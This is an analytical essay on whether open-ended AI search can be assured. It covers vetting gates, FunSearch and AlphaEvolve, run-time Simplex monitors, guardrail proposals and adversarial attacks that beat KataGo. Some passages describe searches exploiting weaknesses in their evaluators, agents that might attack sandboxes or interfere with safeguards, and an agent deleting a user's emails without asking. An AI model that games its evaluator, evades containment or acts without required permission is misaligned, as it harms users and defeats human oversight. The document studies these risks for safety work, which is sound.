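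In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is often a guess about which conditions will lead to useful inventions. Suppose the owner of the aircraft program wants safe and efficient aircraft. She tells the program to keep any design that flies in simulation and differs from the earlier ones, a rule that doesn't address passenger safety. If the program produces a flight controller that learns, the controller may come to aim for a steady altimeter reading, which works well until the altimeter fails. The owner's goal of safety has then been lost, even though the program did exactly what she told it to do.

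Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy or an organization that funds research. Such people have influence, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The breeders could choose which animals reproduced in every generation, whereas nobody could control the toads' breeding after their release.

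Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that would help settle the matter. One is to run a search for a while, split it into copies that differ only in their random numbers, and measure how far they diverge. Another is to have a search find as many new behaviors as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall. If the copies produced very different inventions but similar hazards, designers would have some reason to trust their influence over the hazards. But if a small random difference led to a new kind of hazard, the critics' case would be much stronger.

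Ecoffet and colleagues do not assume that weaker control is always bad. They think that much of what is valuable in human life depends on people's ability to question the drives that evolution gave them, and they suggest that it might even be desirable for artificial agents to go beyond the incentives of the search that produced them. But an assessor could hardly approve a flight controller on the hope that it will depart from its incentives in a beneficial way.

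### Seven risks

Sheth and colleagues, who want assessors to keep tracking safety after deployment, list seven risks of open-ended AI:

1. Its unpredictability makes harmful outcomes hard to anticipate.
2. Its designers give up control in exchange for creativity, and have to keep updating their guidance.
3. Its values emerge from the process and can change over time, so alignment with human values may not last.
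4. Its results are hard to reproduce or to trace to a cause.
5. It can use a lot of resources for uncertain returns.
6. It may outpace society's ability to adapt, mislead people, and leave nobody clearly responsible for harm.
7. It forces a trade-off between safety, speed and novelty.

These problems do not all count equally against deployment. Sheth and colleagues illustrate the waste of resources with FunSearch, a program that needed about a million iterations to find a useful new rule for packing objects into bins. That many iterations made the search inefficient, but it did not make the packing rule more dangerous.

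Poor traceability is more serious. Airlines and regulators learn from accidents by finding the cause and correcting it in every aircraft of the same type. If investigators cannot work out how an agent acquired a dangerous behavior, they will struggle to show that they have removed it. The problem is smaller when operators run a search on their own computers, because they can log each step and save copies, which would let them replay much of what happened. When an agent learns from live traffic, operators can log the traffic but cannot rerun it to find out what the agent would have learned otherwise.

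Sheth and colleagues are concerned about unconstrained deployment where failures could be severe or irreversible, and they accept weaker guarantees in art and games. They are less clear about whether development should also wait. They write in their statement of position that people must address the risks "before further development", but in a later reply to critics they write that the paper does not call for broad constraints on development. Their arguments mostly support the narrower demand in the title, which is about deployment.

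*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defends another graded view. It argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance, but that they need to predict only indicators such as success or safety, not everything a system does. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5 percent. One gets worse in a regular way as roads become more winding, so its owner can tell which trips to avoid. Another shows no simple pattern that would help its owner choose. The first is the better system even though the averages are the same. The paper applies the same idea to a marketing speech, where the client wants the words to be surprising but wants to know beforehand that they will not be offensive.

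### Surprising output and surprising harm

The critics' argument from novelty to danger requires that surprising outputs lead to surprising harms, which does not follow from the definition of open-endedness.

Sheth and colleagues try to narrow the gap by arguing that the observer assigns ever lower probabilities to some later artifacts. This doesn't follow from the definition alone, because average error and average probability can both rise if an observer is usually right and occasionally very wrong. More importantly, an improbable artifact need not be harmful, just as any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards is extremely improbable but harmless.

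A clearer counterexample is a machine that prints new theorems forever and can do nothing else. Suppose that a mathematician who reads them keeps learning and keeps being surprised, so that the machine is open-ended for her. Suppose also that no theorem it can print would do harm above the accepted limit $\epsilon$. Write $\mathcal{A}$ for everything the machine can produce, and keep $h$ for harm and $R_t$ for the risk estimated at time $t$. Then

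$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal{A}} h(a)\le\epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon \ \text{ for all } t<t',$$

because an average cannot be larger than the largest value. The observer's skill at predicting theorems makes no difference. An engineer who had forgotten all her mathematics could approve the machine, provided that she knew what it was connected to.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar argument about nuclear power. Some people fear that a civil reactor could explode like a nuclear bomb. One reply is that the core does not contain enough fissile material. Another would be that it does contain enough, but that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the material together in a way that causes such an explosion. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the first reply much stronger, and it doesn't require anyone to predict how a meltdown would unfold.

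So unpredictable output does not always imply unpredictable harm. But the theorem machine is safe only because we assume that it can do nothing but produce theorems and that no theorem is dangerous, and few useful systems meet both conditions.

The counterexample no longer holds when the artifacts can act. If the machine prints programs and somebody runs them, its possible effects include everything those programs can do on that computer. If it produces robot controllers, they include everything the robot can do. A deployed open-ended agent is always in this position, because its artifacts are its own actions and skills. Sheth and colleagues mention an agent that began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first, which it could not have done if it could only print suggestions.

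It also stops working when an artifact does nothing by itself but is dangerous to use. Sheth and colleagues give the example of scientific discoveries that enable dangerous biological agents. Even a theorem can be dangerous, since a proof that contained a fast method for factoring large numbers would let its readers break some widely used encryption. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a society whose scientists study whatever they like and share everything. It would probably make more discoveries than a society in which a central agency controls research, but those discoveries might include better weapons. Anyone assessing an open-ended system therefore has to consider what people might do with its results. Keeping the printer's output in a locked room would prevent misuse but would also make the printer useless.

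Novelty can also make estimates of harm less reliable. Engineers judge a new aircraft with simulators and tests that they developed on earlier ones. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an airplane whose left and right sides differ might defeat an aerodynamic simulator. The approach in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* has the same weakness if its predictor has learned only from ordinary roads and the car starts to drive in a way that no car has driven before. In such cases, the more an artifact surprises the assessors, the less they should trust their estimate of its harm. The dangerous situation, which the condition for a failed certificate in Sheth and colleagues' paper leaves out, is

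$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon< R_{t'}(A_{t'}).$$

An assessor at time $t$ can approve a future artifact that she would reject once she had seen it. If the artifact is an aircraft design, she may be able to reject it before anyone builds it, but if it comes from an agent in service, it may have done harm before she sees it.

### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty "necessarily degrades the third". They use speed to mean how quickly a system generates artifacts, novelty to mean how original those artifacts are, and safety to mean how well the system keeps to constraints and avoids harm. If their claim were true, any system that became both faster and more inventive would become less safe.

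The paper presents the trade-off as a triangle and calls it structural, but it does not derive it and offers little argument for it. Its one example is the agent OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch while its community registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. Sheth and colleagues take this to suggest that capabilities may grow faster than safety mechanisms. That may well be true, but plenty of popular software has security holes, and without a comparison to a slower or less inventive project, we cannot tell whether speed and novelty caused these vulnerabilities. It is also unclear how much of the registry's growth came from agents inventing skills and how much from people adding them.

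"Necessarily" is also too strong. If the owner of the theorem machine bought a second computer and split the work between the two, the theorems would come about twice as fast and be just as new and safe. Designers can improve speed, novelty and safety together until such improvements run out, and nobody has shown that they have. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), a summary from ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the institute of one of the paper's co-authors, says only that tight constraints may limit the creativity that makes open-ended AI valuable.

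A narrower version of the trade-off is easy to derive. Suppose reviewers have $C$ hours a week and need $k(n)$ hours to check an artifact of novelty $n$, with stranger artifacts taking longer. If a system releases $r$ artifacts a week and the reviewers must check all of them, then

$$r\,k(n)\le C.$$

Reviewers with 100 hours a week can check twenty familiar designs at five hours each, or two very strange ones at fifty hours each. If the system releases more than they can check, some designs go into use unchecked. This would explain why Sheth and colleagues recommend slower exploration and more conservative novelty in drug discovery and medical diagnosis, where an unchecked mistake can injure someone. They also suggest a limit on how much successive artifacts may differ, which would help keep each check short.

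But this trade-off depends on things that people can change. A company can hire more reviewers, build better tools for them, or limit what the system is connected to so that fewer artifacts need a full check. The trade-off would be permanent only if the work of checking always grew faster than the capacity to do it, and Sheth and colleagues give no evidence about that.

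## The proposal to confine the search and vet its results separately

Under the third position, called propose-and-vet here, operators confine the search and release only results that have passed a separate check. An aviation authority, for example, would assess one design rather than the program that produced it. This works only if an artifact's use can be delayed until reviewers have checked it.

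### How the loop works

A person first describes the problem and writes an evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions. A generator then produces candidates by varying earlier ones. In recent systems the generator is a language model that rewrites computer code, a step that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to mutation in natural selection. The evaluator runs each candidate in a sandbox and scores it. An archive keeps the best candidates, usually with some weaker ones that work differently, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. The generator draws on the archive for the next round.

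When the search ends, its owners take out the best candidate and submit it to a gate, a second set of checks such as tests on new data, a mathematical proof, physical trials or expert review. A candidate that passes goes into use unchanged, and the search can no longer alter it.

The evaluator and the gate both test candidates, but they need to be separate because the search adapts to the evaluator. If candidates can gain points by exploiting a weakness in the evaluator, thousands of rounds of variation may well find it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) rescored programs from such searches on hidden tests. One program that had improved on the search's own tests lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones. A gate can also lose its independence if the owners keep submitting new candidates until one passes. They are then in effect using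 the gate as a second evaluator, and the candidate that passes may have done so by luck.

### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes Google DeepMind's FunSearch, an early version of the loop that used a language model. The user writes most of a program as a fixed skeleton, and FunSearch rewrites only the part that makes the important decision. One task was bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and the program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. FunSearch evolved only the function that scored the bins, while the skeleton kept track of the items and bins and put each item into the highest-scoring bin.

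In each round, FunSearch showed the language model two earlier versions of the function, in order of their scores, and asked for a new one. The evaluator threw out any program that ran for too long, used too much memory or gave an invalid answer. FunSearch kept the rest in several separate populations. Every four hours it deleted the worse half of these populations and restarted each from a good program in one of the others.

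Best fit, a common rule for bin packing, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. The rules that FunSearch found do this only when the fit is very tight. Otherwise they usually choose a bin that will have more space left, which avoids small gaps that will never be filled. After the search ended, the researchers tested a rule on standard benchmark problems, most of them larger than any used to evolve it. On the set with the largest problems, best fit used 4.94 percent more bins than a theoretical lower limit, and the new rule used 2.47 percent more.

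Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples from the language model for the results in their paper. Sheth and colleagues, who cite FunSearch as an example of inefficiency, attribute the million samples to the bin-packing rule alone, but the FunSearch paper gives that figure for all its results. A person could not have read that many programs, but the evaluator discarded nearly all of them, so people needed to study only a few short ones at the end. In another problem, the researchers noticed a symmetry in a program's code and used it to guide the search to better results.

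FunSearch works best on problems with a fast evaluator, a score that shows small improvements, and a skeleton with one part to evolve. Romera-Paredes and colleagues exclude theorem proving because it is unclear how to score a partly correct proof.

### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the successor to FunSearch, can change whole files of code, up to hundreds of lines, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. In each round, it puts a parent program and other promising programs from its archive into a prompt with their scores, and a language model generates specific edits. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program through the evaluator, and stores it with its results. To save time, the user can arrange the tests in order of difficulty so that weak programs drop out early. The user can also spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate.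 But the evaluation has to be automatic, which excludes problems that require manual experiments.

Google used an early version to improve how Borg, the software that manages its data centers, assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job even if its processors are idle, so the idle capacity is stranded. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for ranking the available machines. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take up, and let $m$ be the corresponding share of its free memory. The machine's score is

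$$s=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. The two fractions add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal, and to more than 2 otherwise, so the rule penalizes lopsided placements. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 8 gigabytes free would give up half of each and scores −3. A machine with 4 cores and 40 gigabytes free would give up half its processor capacity but only a tenth of its memory, and it scores −5.8. If the job went there, the machine would have 36 gigabytes left but only 2 cores to use them with.

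During the search, a simulator scored candidate rules on past records of Google's workloads. The engineers then tested the winner on recent data that the search had not seen, found that it beat the rule in use, and deployed it in all of Google's data centers. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources, and that measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had by then been in production for over a year.

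The gate for this rule could be fairly light because the rule ranks only machines that Borg has already found to be available and able to run the job. A bad rule could waste a lot of capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine that could not run it. As with the theorem machine, most of the safety comes from what the artifact is connected to rather than from anyone's ability to predict the search. The engineers also chose AlphaEvolve over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because it produced a few lines of code that they could read and debug.

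A mistake in a computer chip is much harder to correct than a bad scheduling rule. AlphaEvolve also worked on an arithmetic circuit in Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which the company trains and runs its AI models. It removed unnecessary bits to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing what it computes. The change then had to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly, and TPU designers also checked it. Google included it in a forthcoming chip. The benefit of this discovery was modest, since standard design tools independently made the same improvement at a later stage.

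The difference between an evaluator and a gate is clearest in another of Google's projects, which sped up a component of a large language model by 32 percent. During the search, an automatic check compared each candidate's output to that of the original code on random inputs. The check was quick enough to run on every candidate but could miss errors that appear only on rare inputs. Before accepting the final version, human experts confirmed that it was correct for all possible inputs.

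*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more security-sensitive case. Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it, but is very slow. AlphaEvolve searched for faster code, and an evaluator ran each candidate in a sandbox on real TPUs. For one of the two encryption schemes, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the new code, decrypted the results and compared them to the right answers. For the other, it used a hidden set of test cases. The evaluator also had to reject changes to the settings that would weaken the encryption below an accepted standard. Within 24 hours the search had made a central operation 2.5 times as fast, mostly by removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats.

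A programmer still had to review the best program before merging it into the software library. In principle, an automatic check that the old and new code always do the same thing could reduce this work, but Gorantala and colleagues call that an unsolved research problem. They also warn that code written by a language model may be open to side-channel attacks, which exploit clues such as how long a computation takes. Tests of a program's output would not reveal this fault, because the program can leak secrets while giving the right answers. For their first case study they chose homomorphic encryption, where the data is already encrypted.

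By 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says that one of its circuit designs was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. AlphaEvolve also reduced unnecessary writing of data in Spanner, Google's database, by 20 percent. It improved a Google model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 percent. Outside Google, it shortened a logistics company's routes by more than 15,000 kilometers a year. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, announced its release to the company's cloud customers, so other businesses can now run their own searches.

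These are Google's own figures, and the 2026 account includes little detail about how anyone vetted the results. Still, the counterintuitive circuit illustrates what propose-and-vet is meant to achieve. Engineers don't need to have expected a circuit's design if they can verify that it computes the right function.

AlphaEvolve's record is weaker evidence about open-ended search than it might seem, however, because a person chooses each problem and supplies the score to improve. The engineers who vet the results therefore know what kind of thing to expect. One circuit surprised Google's engineers, but they had asked for a circuit and had tools to verify it. A search that kept whatever was new and interesting might produce something for which no test exists yet. Engineers would then have to work out what could go wrong with it before they could design a test.

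### An antenna designed by evolution

The propose-and-vet approach is older than language models and is not limited to software. In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas that a computer had evolved. SpaceNews wrote before the launch that the antennas looked like bent paperclips. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) describes the two programs that searched for designs. One varied a list of numbers that defined the antenna's shape, and the other varied a set of instructions for building it.

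The team built and tested the best antenna from each program. Both evolved antennas performed better than a conventional one that an outside contractor had designed for the same mission. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues identify the contractor's antenna as a quadrifilar helix, which is made of four wires wound into a spiral.

NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit while the first evolved antennas were going through flight-qualification tests, according to the agency's own account, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. The new orbit changed the antenna requirements, so the team adjusted the scoring, ran the search again, and within a month had built and tested prototypes of two new designs. NASA approved one of them, and the flight-qualified versions it installed on the satellites became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

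NASA tested and approved the antenna, not the programs that designed it. Neither account mentions any certification of the search process. Certification would probably have added little, because the programs stayed on the ground and the antenna's performance did not depend on how its shape was found. An antenna is also easy to vet because it has no memory and makes no decisions, and engineers can measure in a laboratory how well it sends and receives signals. A flight controller from the same kind of search would need much more testing, because its behavior would depend on what happened during the flight.

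### Checking actions while a system runs

People could check the antenna, the circuit and the scheduling rule before using them, but once an agent is in service, there is often no time to review an action before it takes effect. A run-time monitor may have a fraction of a second to prevent an accident, whereas review at a gate can take months and cover every use of an artifact.

One solution is the Simplex arrangement, which uses an independent monitor of the kind that Bloomfield and Rushby call for. A complex controller that nobody can fully assure runs the system until the monitor detects danger and hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have assured. The simple controller may be slower or less efficient, but it has to keep the system safe. Let $x$ be the current state of the system and $R$ the set of states from which the simple controller can still avoid an accident. Let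 $\Delta$ be the time that the monitor needs to notice a problem and switch controllers, and let $\mathrm{Reach}_\Delta(x)$ contain every state that the system could enter within that time, whatever the complex controller did. The rule is then

$$\text{controller}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{complex} & \text{if } \mathrm{Reach}_\Delta(x)\subseteq R,\\ \text{simple} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 meters per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the monitor takes half a second to switch to an emergency braking system. In that half second, the worst the AI can do is accelerate. If the car can gain 4 meters per second every second, it will travel 10.5 meters and reach 22 meters per second. If the brakes can slow it by 5 meters per second every second, it will need another 48.4 meters to stop. The monitor must therefore start switching when the obstacle is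 about 59 meters away. The calculation depends only on the car's speed, the monitor's delay and the limits of the engine and brakes.

In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, a paper for the ESREL conference on safety and reliability, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that arrangements of this kind can make an AI-enabled system safe without any assurance of the AI itself. They think much research makes the problem unnecessarily hard by trying to make the AI safe. For example, if a car has AI cruise control and a separate system that prevents collisions, odd behavior by the AI may make the ride unpleasant, but they count this as a reliability problem, not a safety problem.

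The proposal covers two ways of adding AI to an existing industrial system. In the first, the plant already has a safety system that is independent of its normal controls, as nuclear power plants do. The engineers keep the old controller and add an AI and a monitor. In every control cycle, the monitor checks the plant's state and selects either the AI or the old controller to control the plant in the next cycle. The engineers then have to show only that these additions don't interfere with the safety system.

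In the other case, the old controller is also responsible for safety, so more depends on the monitor. The engineers must show that the monitor will detect trouble and switch in time, that the old controller can then keep the plant safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Whether this works depends mostly on how quickly the plant can change. A chemical tank that takes ten minutes to overheat leaves plenty of time to switch, but an aircraft close to the ground may leave almost none.

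Winther and Fredriksen also conclude that, because the argument treats the AI as a black box, it makes little difference whether the AI keeps learning in service. If they are right, a run-time monitor, unlike a gate, could allow a controller to keep inventing new ways to operate a plant while people depend on it.

This seems right for simple physical dangers, but there are at least two complications. One is that the independent safety system can itself fail, so it matters how often the AI triggers it. Suppose it fails once every 10,000 emergencies. If the old controller causes one emergency a year, the yearly probability of an accident from this source is about 1 in 10,000. If an AI that explores more causes one every week, the probability rises to about 1 in 190. The monitor therefore affects safety even in a plant with an independent safety system, because it has to return control to the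 old controller early enough to keep emergencies rare.

A more inventive AI may also find more ways to interfere with its own safeguards. An AI that can only open and close valves is easy to keep away from the old controller's software, but it may be much harder to isolate one that learns to write and run programs on the same network. Showing that the AI cannot make the old controller fail may therefore require new evidence as the AI's abilities grow, even if the plant stays the same.

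Winther and Fredriksen also limit their argument to physical systems under automatic control. No short list of measurements, like a reactor's temperature and pressure, would reveal every serious danger from an agent that sends messages, trades shares or writes software. Switching the agent off also doesn't undo a message someone has already read.

### What the proposal depends on

For an open-ended search with high-stakes results, propose-and-vet depends on four conditions. Determining whether each one holds requires evidence about the particular search and its results.

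1. Does the search stay confined? The evaluator has to run candidates in order to score them, so even a rejected candidate has done something. FunSearch's programs could do little harm within their limits on time and memory, but an agent capable of attacking its sandbox needs stronger containment. Approved results can also change the search. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do part of the computation for training Gemini, the family of language models on which AlphaEvolve itself runs. It cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, which is harmless, but a search that redesigned its own models or evaluator would need a gate for those changes too.

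2. Is vetting reliable and affordable? The gate must rarely accept a harmful artifact, even when the search is very good at producing things that look right. A long search also gives it more chances to make a mistake. If a gate wrongly passes one harmful artifact in 10,000, and the search submits 100,000 harmful ones, about ten will get through. Human effort is a further limit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. If the work of deciding what counts as a valid solution grows with the novelty of the results, cheaper generation will not help much.

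3. Does the accepted artifact stop changing? A gate approves the thing it examined, so its approval says little about a controller that has since learned something new. A fixed artifact can also become unsuitable because its surroundings change. NASA's first evolved antennas were the same pieces of metal after the change of orbit as before it, but they no longer suited the mission, and the replacements had to go through testing of their own. Whoever relies on an approval therefore needs to know which changes, in the artifact or in its surroundings, would make it expire.

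4. Can people repair the errors that slip through? If the scheduling rule had started to waste capacity, Google could have gone back to the old one. A faulty circuit would have been built into every chip, and NASA could not have sent an engineer to replace a faulty antenna in orbit. Even so, the likely losses would have been money, chips or contact with a satellite. If the artifact were a medicine or a living organism released into the wild, the damage might be permanent by the time anyone noticed it.

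## Whether high-stakes uses need open-ended systems or only narrow optimizers

The operators of a power plant or a hospital need particular jobs done well, not a machine that can discover anything. A narrow optimizer exceeds humans at one fixed, specified task and does not set itself new ones. If narrow optimizers can do all the critical work, people lose little by keeping open-ended systems out of it, and the conflict between discovery and assurance will seldom come up in practice. This holds even if superhuman AI in general must be open-ended. If some critical work does need a system that keeps inventing, people must either find a way to assure such a system or accept that the work will be done less well.

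### Two ways of doing without an open-ended agent

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each perform a task. He calls this Comprehensive AI Services. His example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe is language translation. The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new services under human guidance. When a new task arises, people get a new product for it instead of relying on an existing agent to teach itself.

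The proposal keeps nearly everything people want from AI, including automated AI research. It gives up the single agent that plans and acts across all fields on its own initiative, and Drexler thinks such agents "offer no compelling value". He acknowledges that services could still help malicious people, or help someone build the dangerous agents he wants to avoid. He also thinks researchers need to study further what conditions would stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

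The proposal doesn't get rid of open-endedness. If the collection keeps producing services nobody had thought of, it may well be open-ended for the people who have to assess them. But each service is a separate product, so the proposal is a form of propose-and-vet.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose to give up agency instead. Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would explain and predict but pursue no goals. Scientists could use it to suggest hypotheses and design experiments, and AI researchers could use it to work on safer systems. It could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent. Given a proposed action $a$ in a situation $x$, it would let the action go ahead only if

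$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,x)\le\epsilon,$$

where people choose the limit $\epsilon$ according to the stakes.

To keep the system from developing goals, Bengio and colleagues would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the world. They would also have it answer some questions as if it did not exist, because otherwise its forecast of an election might influence the election and become self-fulfilling. The drawback is that a Scientist AI does not run the experiment or steer the car. A person, or an agent with the Scientist AI as its guardrail, has to do that.

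A Scientist AI would not be a narrow optimizer, because it is meant to understand the world in general. If people ran the experiments it suggested and gave it the results, its theories might stay new and learnable for decades. The combination of people and machine would then be open-ended even though the machine never acted, so removing agency doesn't necessarily remove open-endedness. The guardrail depends on the quality of its theories, which may be poor for very unusual actions. Bengio and colleagues want the system to learn how far to trust its own answers, which would help, but their paper is a research plan and doesn't test a working system.

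They also list simpler ways to make an agent less dangerous. Developers can restrict its knowledge to one field, limit the actions available to it, or let it plan only a short way ahead. An agent restricted in all these ways would be close to a narrow optimizer.

### Fixed tasks and changing tasks

Whether a narrow optimizer is enough depends on whether the task stays the same. New inputs alone don't change the task. A program that predicts the folded shape of proteins may be given a different protein every time, but the question and the standard for a correct answer stay the same. A task changes when the old score no longer measures what people want, or when the methods that used to earn a good score stop working.

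By this standard, protein structure prediction is a fixed task. It also needs no autonomy, since a wrong prediction hurts nobody until someone acts on it. Collision avoidance is mostly fixed too. The system has to detect another vehicle and keep a minimum distance, and engineers can revise it when new kinds of traffic appear, such as small drones. Plasma control means adjusting magnets many times a second to hold the hot gas in a fusion reactor in a chosen shape. This task is fixed as long as the operators choose the shape. Collision avoidance and plasma control do require autonomy, because nobody could approve each emergency maneuver or magnet adjustment, but they don't seem to require invention.

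Epidemic response includes both fixed tasks and tasks that change. Forecasting next week's hospital admissions is a fixed task, even if modelers must keep refitting their models as the virus mutates. Deciding whether to close schools is a changing one, because a measure that worked in one wave may fail in the next when people are tired of it, and because the public may change how it weighs illness against lost schooling. But officials usually have days to make such a decision, so they could take ideas from an open-ended system without letting it act.

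Defense against new attacks is the hard case. Intruders look for weaknesses the defender has not considered, and a good defense leads them to try other methods. The goal of keeping them out may never change, but the defender's methods must, and an attack on a computer network can do its damage before people have agreed on a response.

Even a changing task doesn't necessarily require an open-ended system. Developers can retrain a narrow system, have it reassessed, and replace the old version, so each version stays fixed while in use. This works if the task changes more slowly than people can train and assess replacements.

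### AlphaGo in training and afterwards

A system can be both open-ended and narrow. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended, although Go is a very narrow task. AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, and they treat the successive policies, or ways of choosing moves, that appeared during training as its artifacts. These policies are novel to expert players because they win with moves that professionals would hardly ever choose. They are also learnable, since people who study AlphaGo's play do better against it, but further training then produces a policy that beats even those people. Hughes and colleagues still describe AlphaGo's intelligence as narrow, and they say that this kind of self-play cannot by itself lead to science that combines ideas from different fields.

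Once the developers stop training and freeze the program, the sequence of new policies ends. If the last policy is $\pi$, then every later artifact is also $\pi$. For an observer whose knowledge stops at time $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]=\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]\quad\text{for all } T,T' \text{ after the freeze,}$$

so nothing later is harder to predict and the novelty condition fails.

The frozen AlphaGo is a narrow optimizer, even though an open-ended process produced it, because it plays Go and sets itself no other task. Its moves can still astonish a spectator, but treating its games as the artifacts does not make it open-ended. Against a fixed range of opponents, the games all come from one fixed distribution, like the pictures on a television showing static. An inventive opponent could keep the games surprising, but then the novelty would come from the opponent.

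### Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple tricks

A frozen Go program should be about as easy to assure as any superhuman system could be. The rules are exact, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and everyone agrees on what counts as failure. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. KataGo's network stayed fixed throughout.

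The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones that searched further before each move.

The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

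Researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the new adversary learned a completely different attack. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7 percent when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo lost 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo, and amateur players can beat the adversary.

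The adversary wins by surrounding a group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes one such game. By move 9, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90 percent. At move 20 the adversary began a small group that looked dead, and from move 74 it used those stones to start an encirclement that took more than a hundred moves. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved its looped group and won easily, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. In another game, KataGo's estimate fell from 91 percent to below 1 percent from one turn to the next. It then jumped back above 99 percent and collapsed twice more before the adversary captured the group.

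Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with looped groups. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a network trained this way, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1 percent of 2,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against the same network playing with 4,096 steps of search.

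Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own practice on looped positions, in later networks that had received more of it. Another was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a winning strategy and KataGo then trained against it. For the last, the researchers built a new Go program on a transformer, a different kind of neural network. They trained new attackers against each defended program, with these results:

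| Defense | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Looped group | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Looped group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Looped group, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Looped group, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
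| Nine rounds | Looped group, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Looped group | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, adds that the 65 percent in the first row falls to 27 percent when KataGo searches 16 times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack takes little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defense. But the defended programs kept losing to small variations on the same idea, which humans find no harder to deal with than the original.

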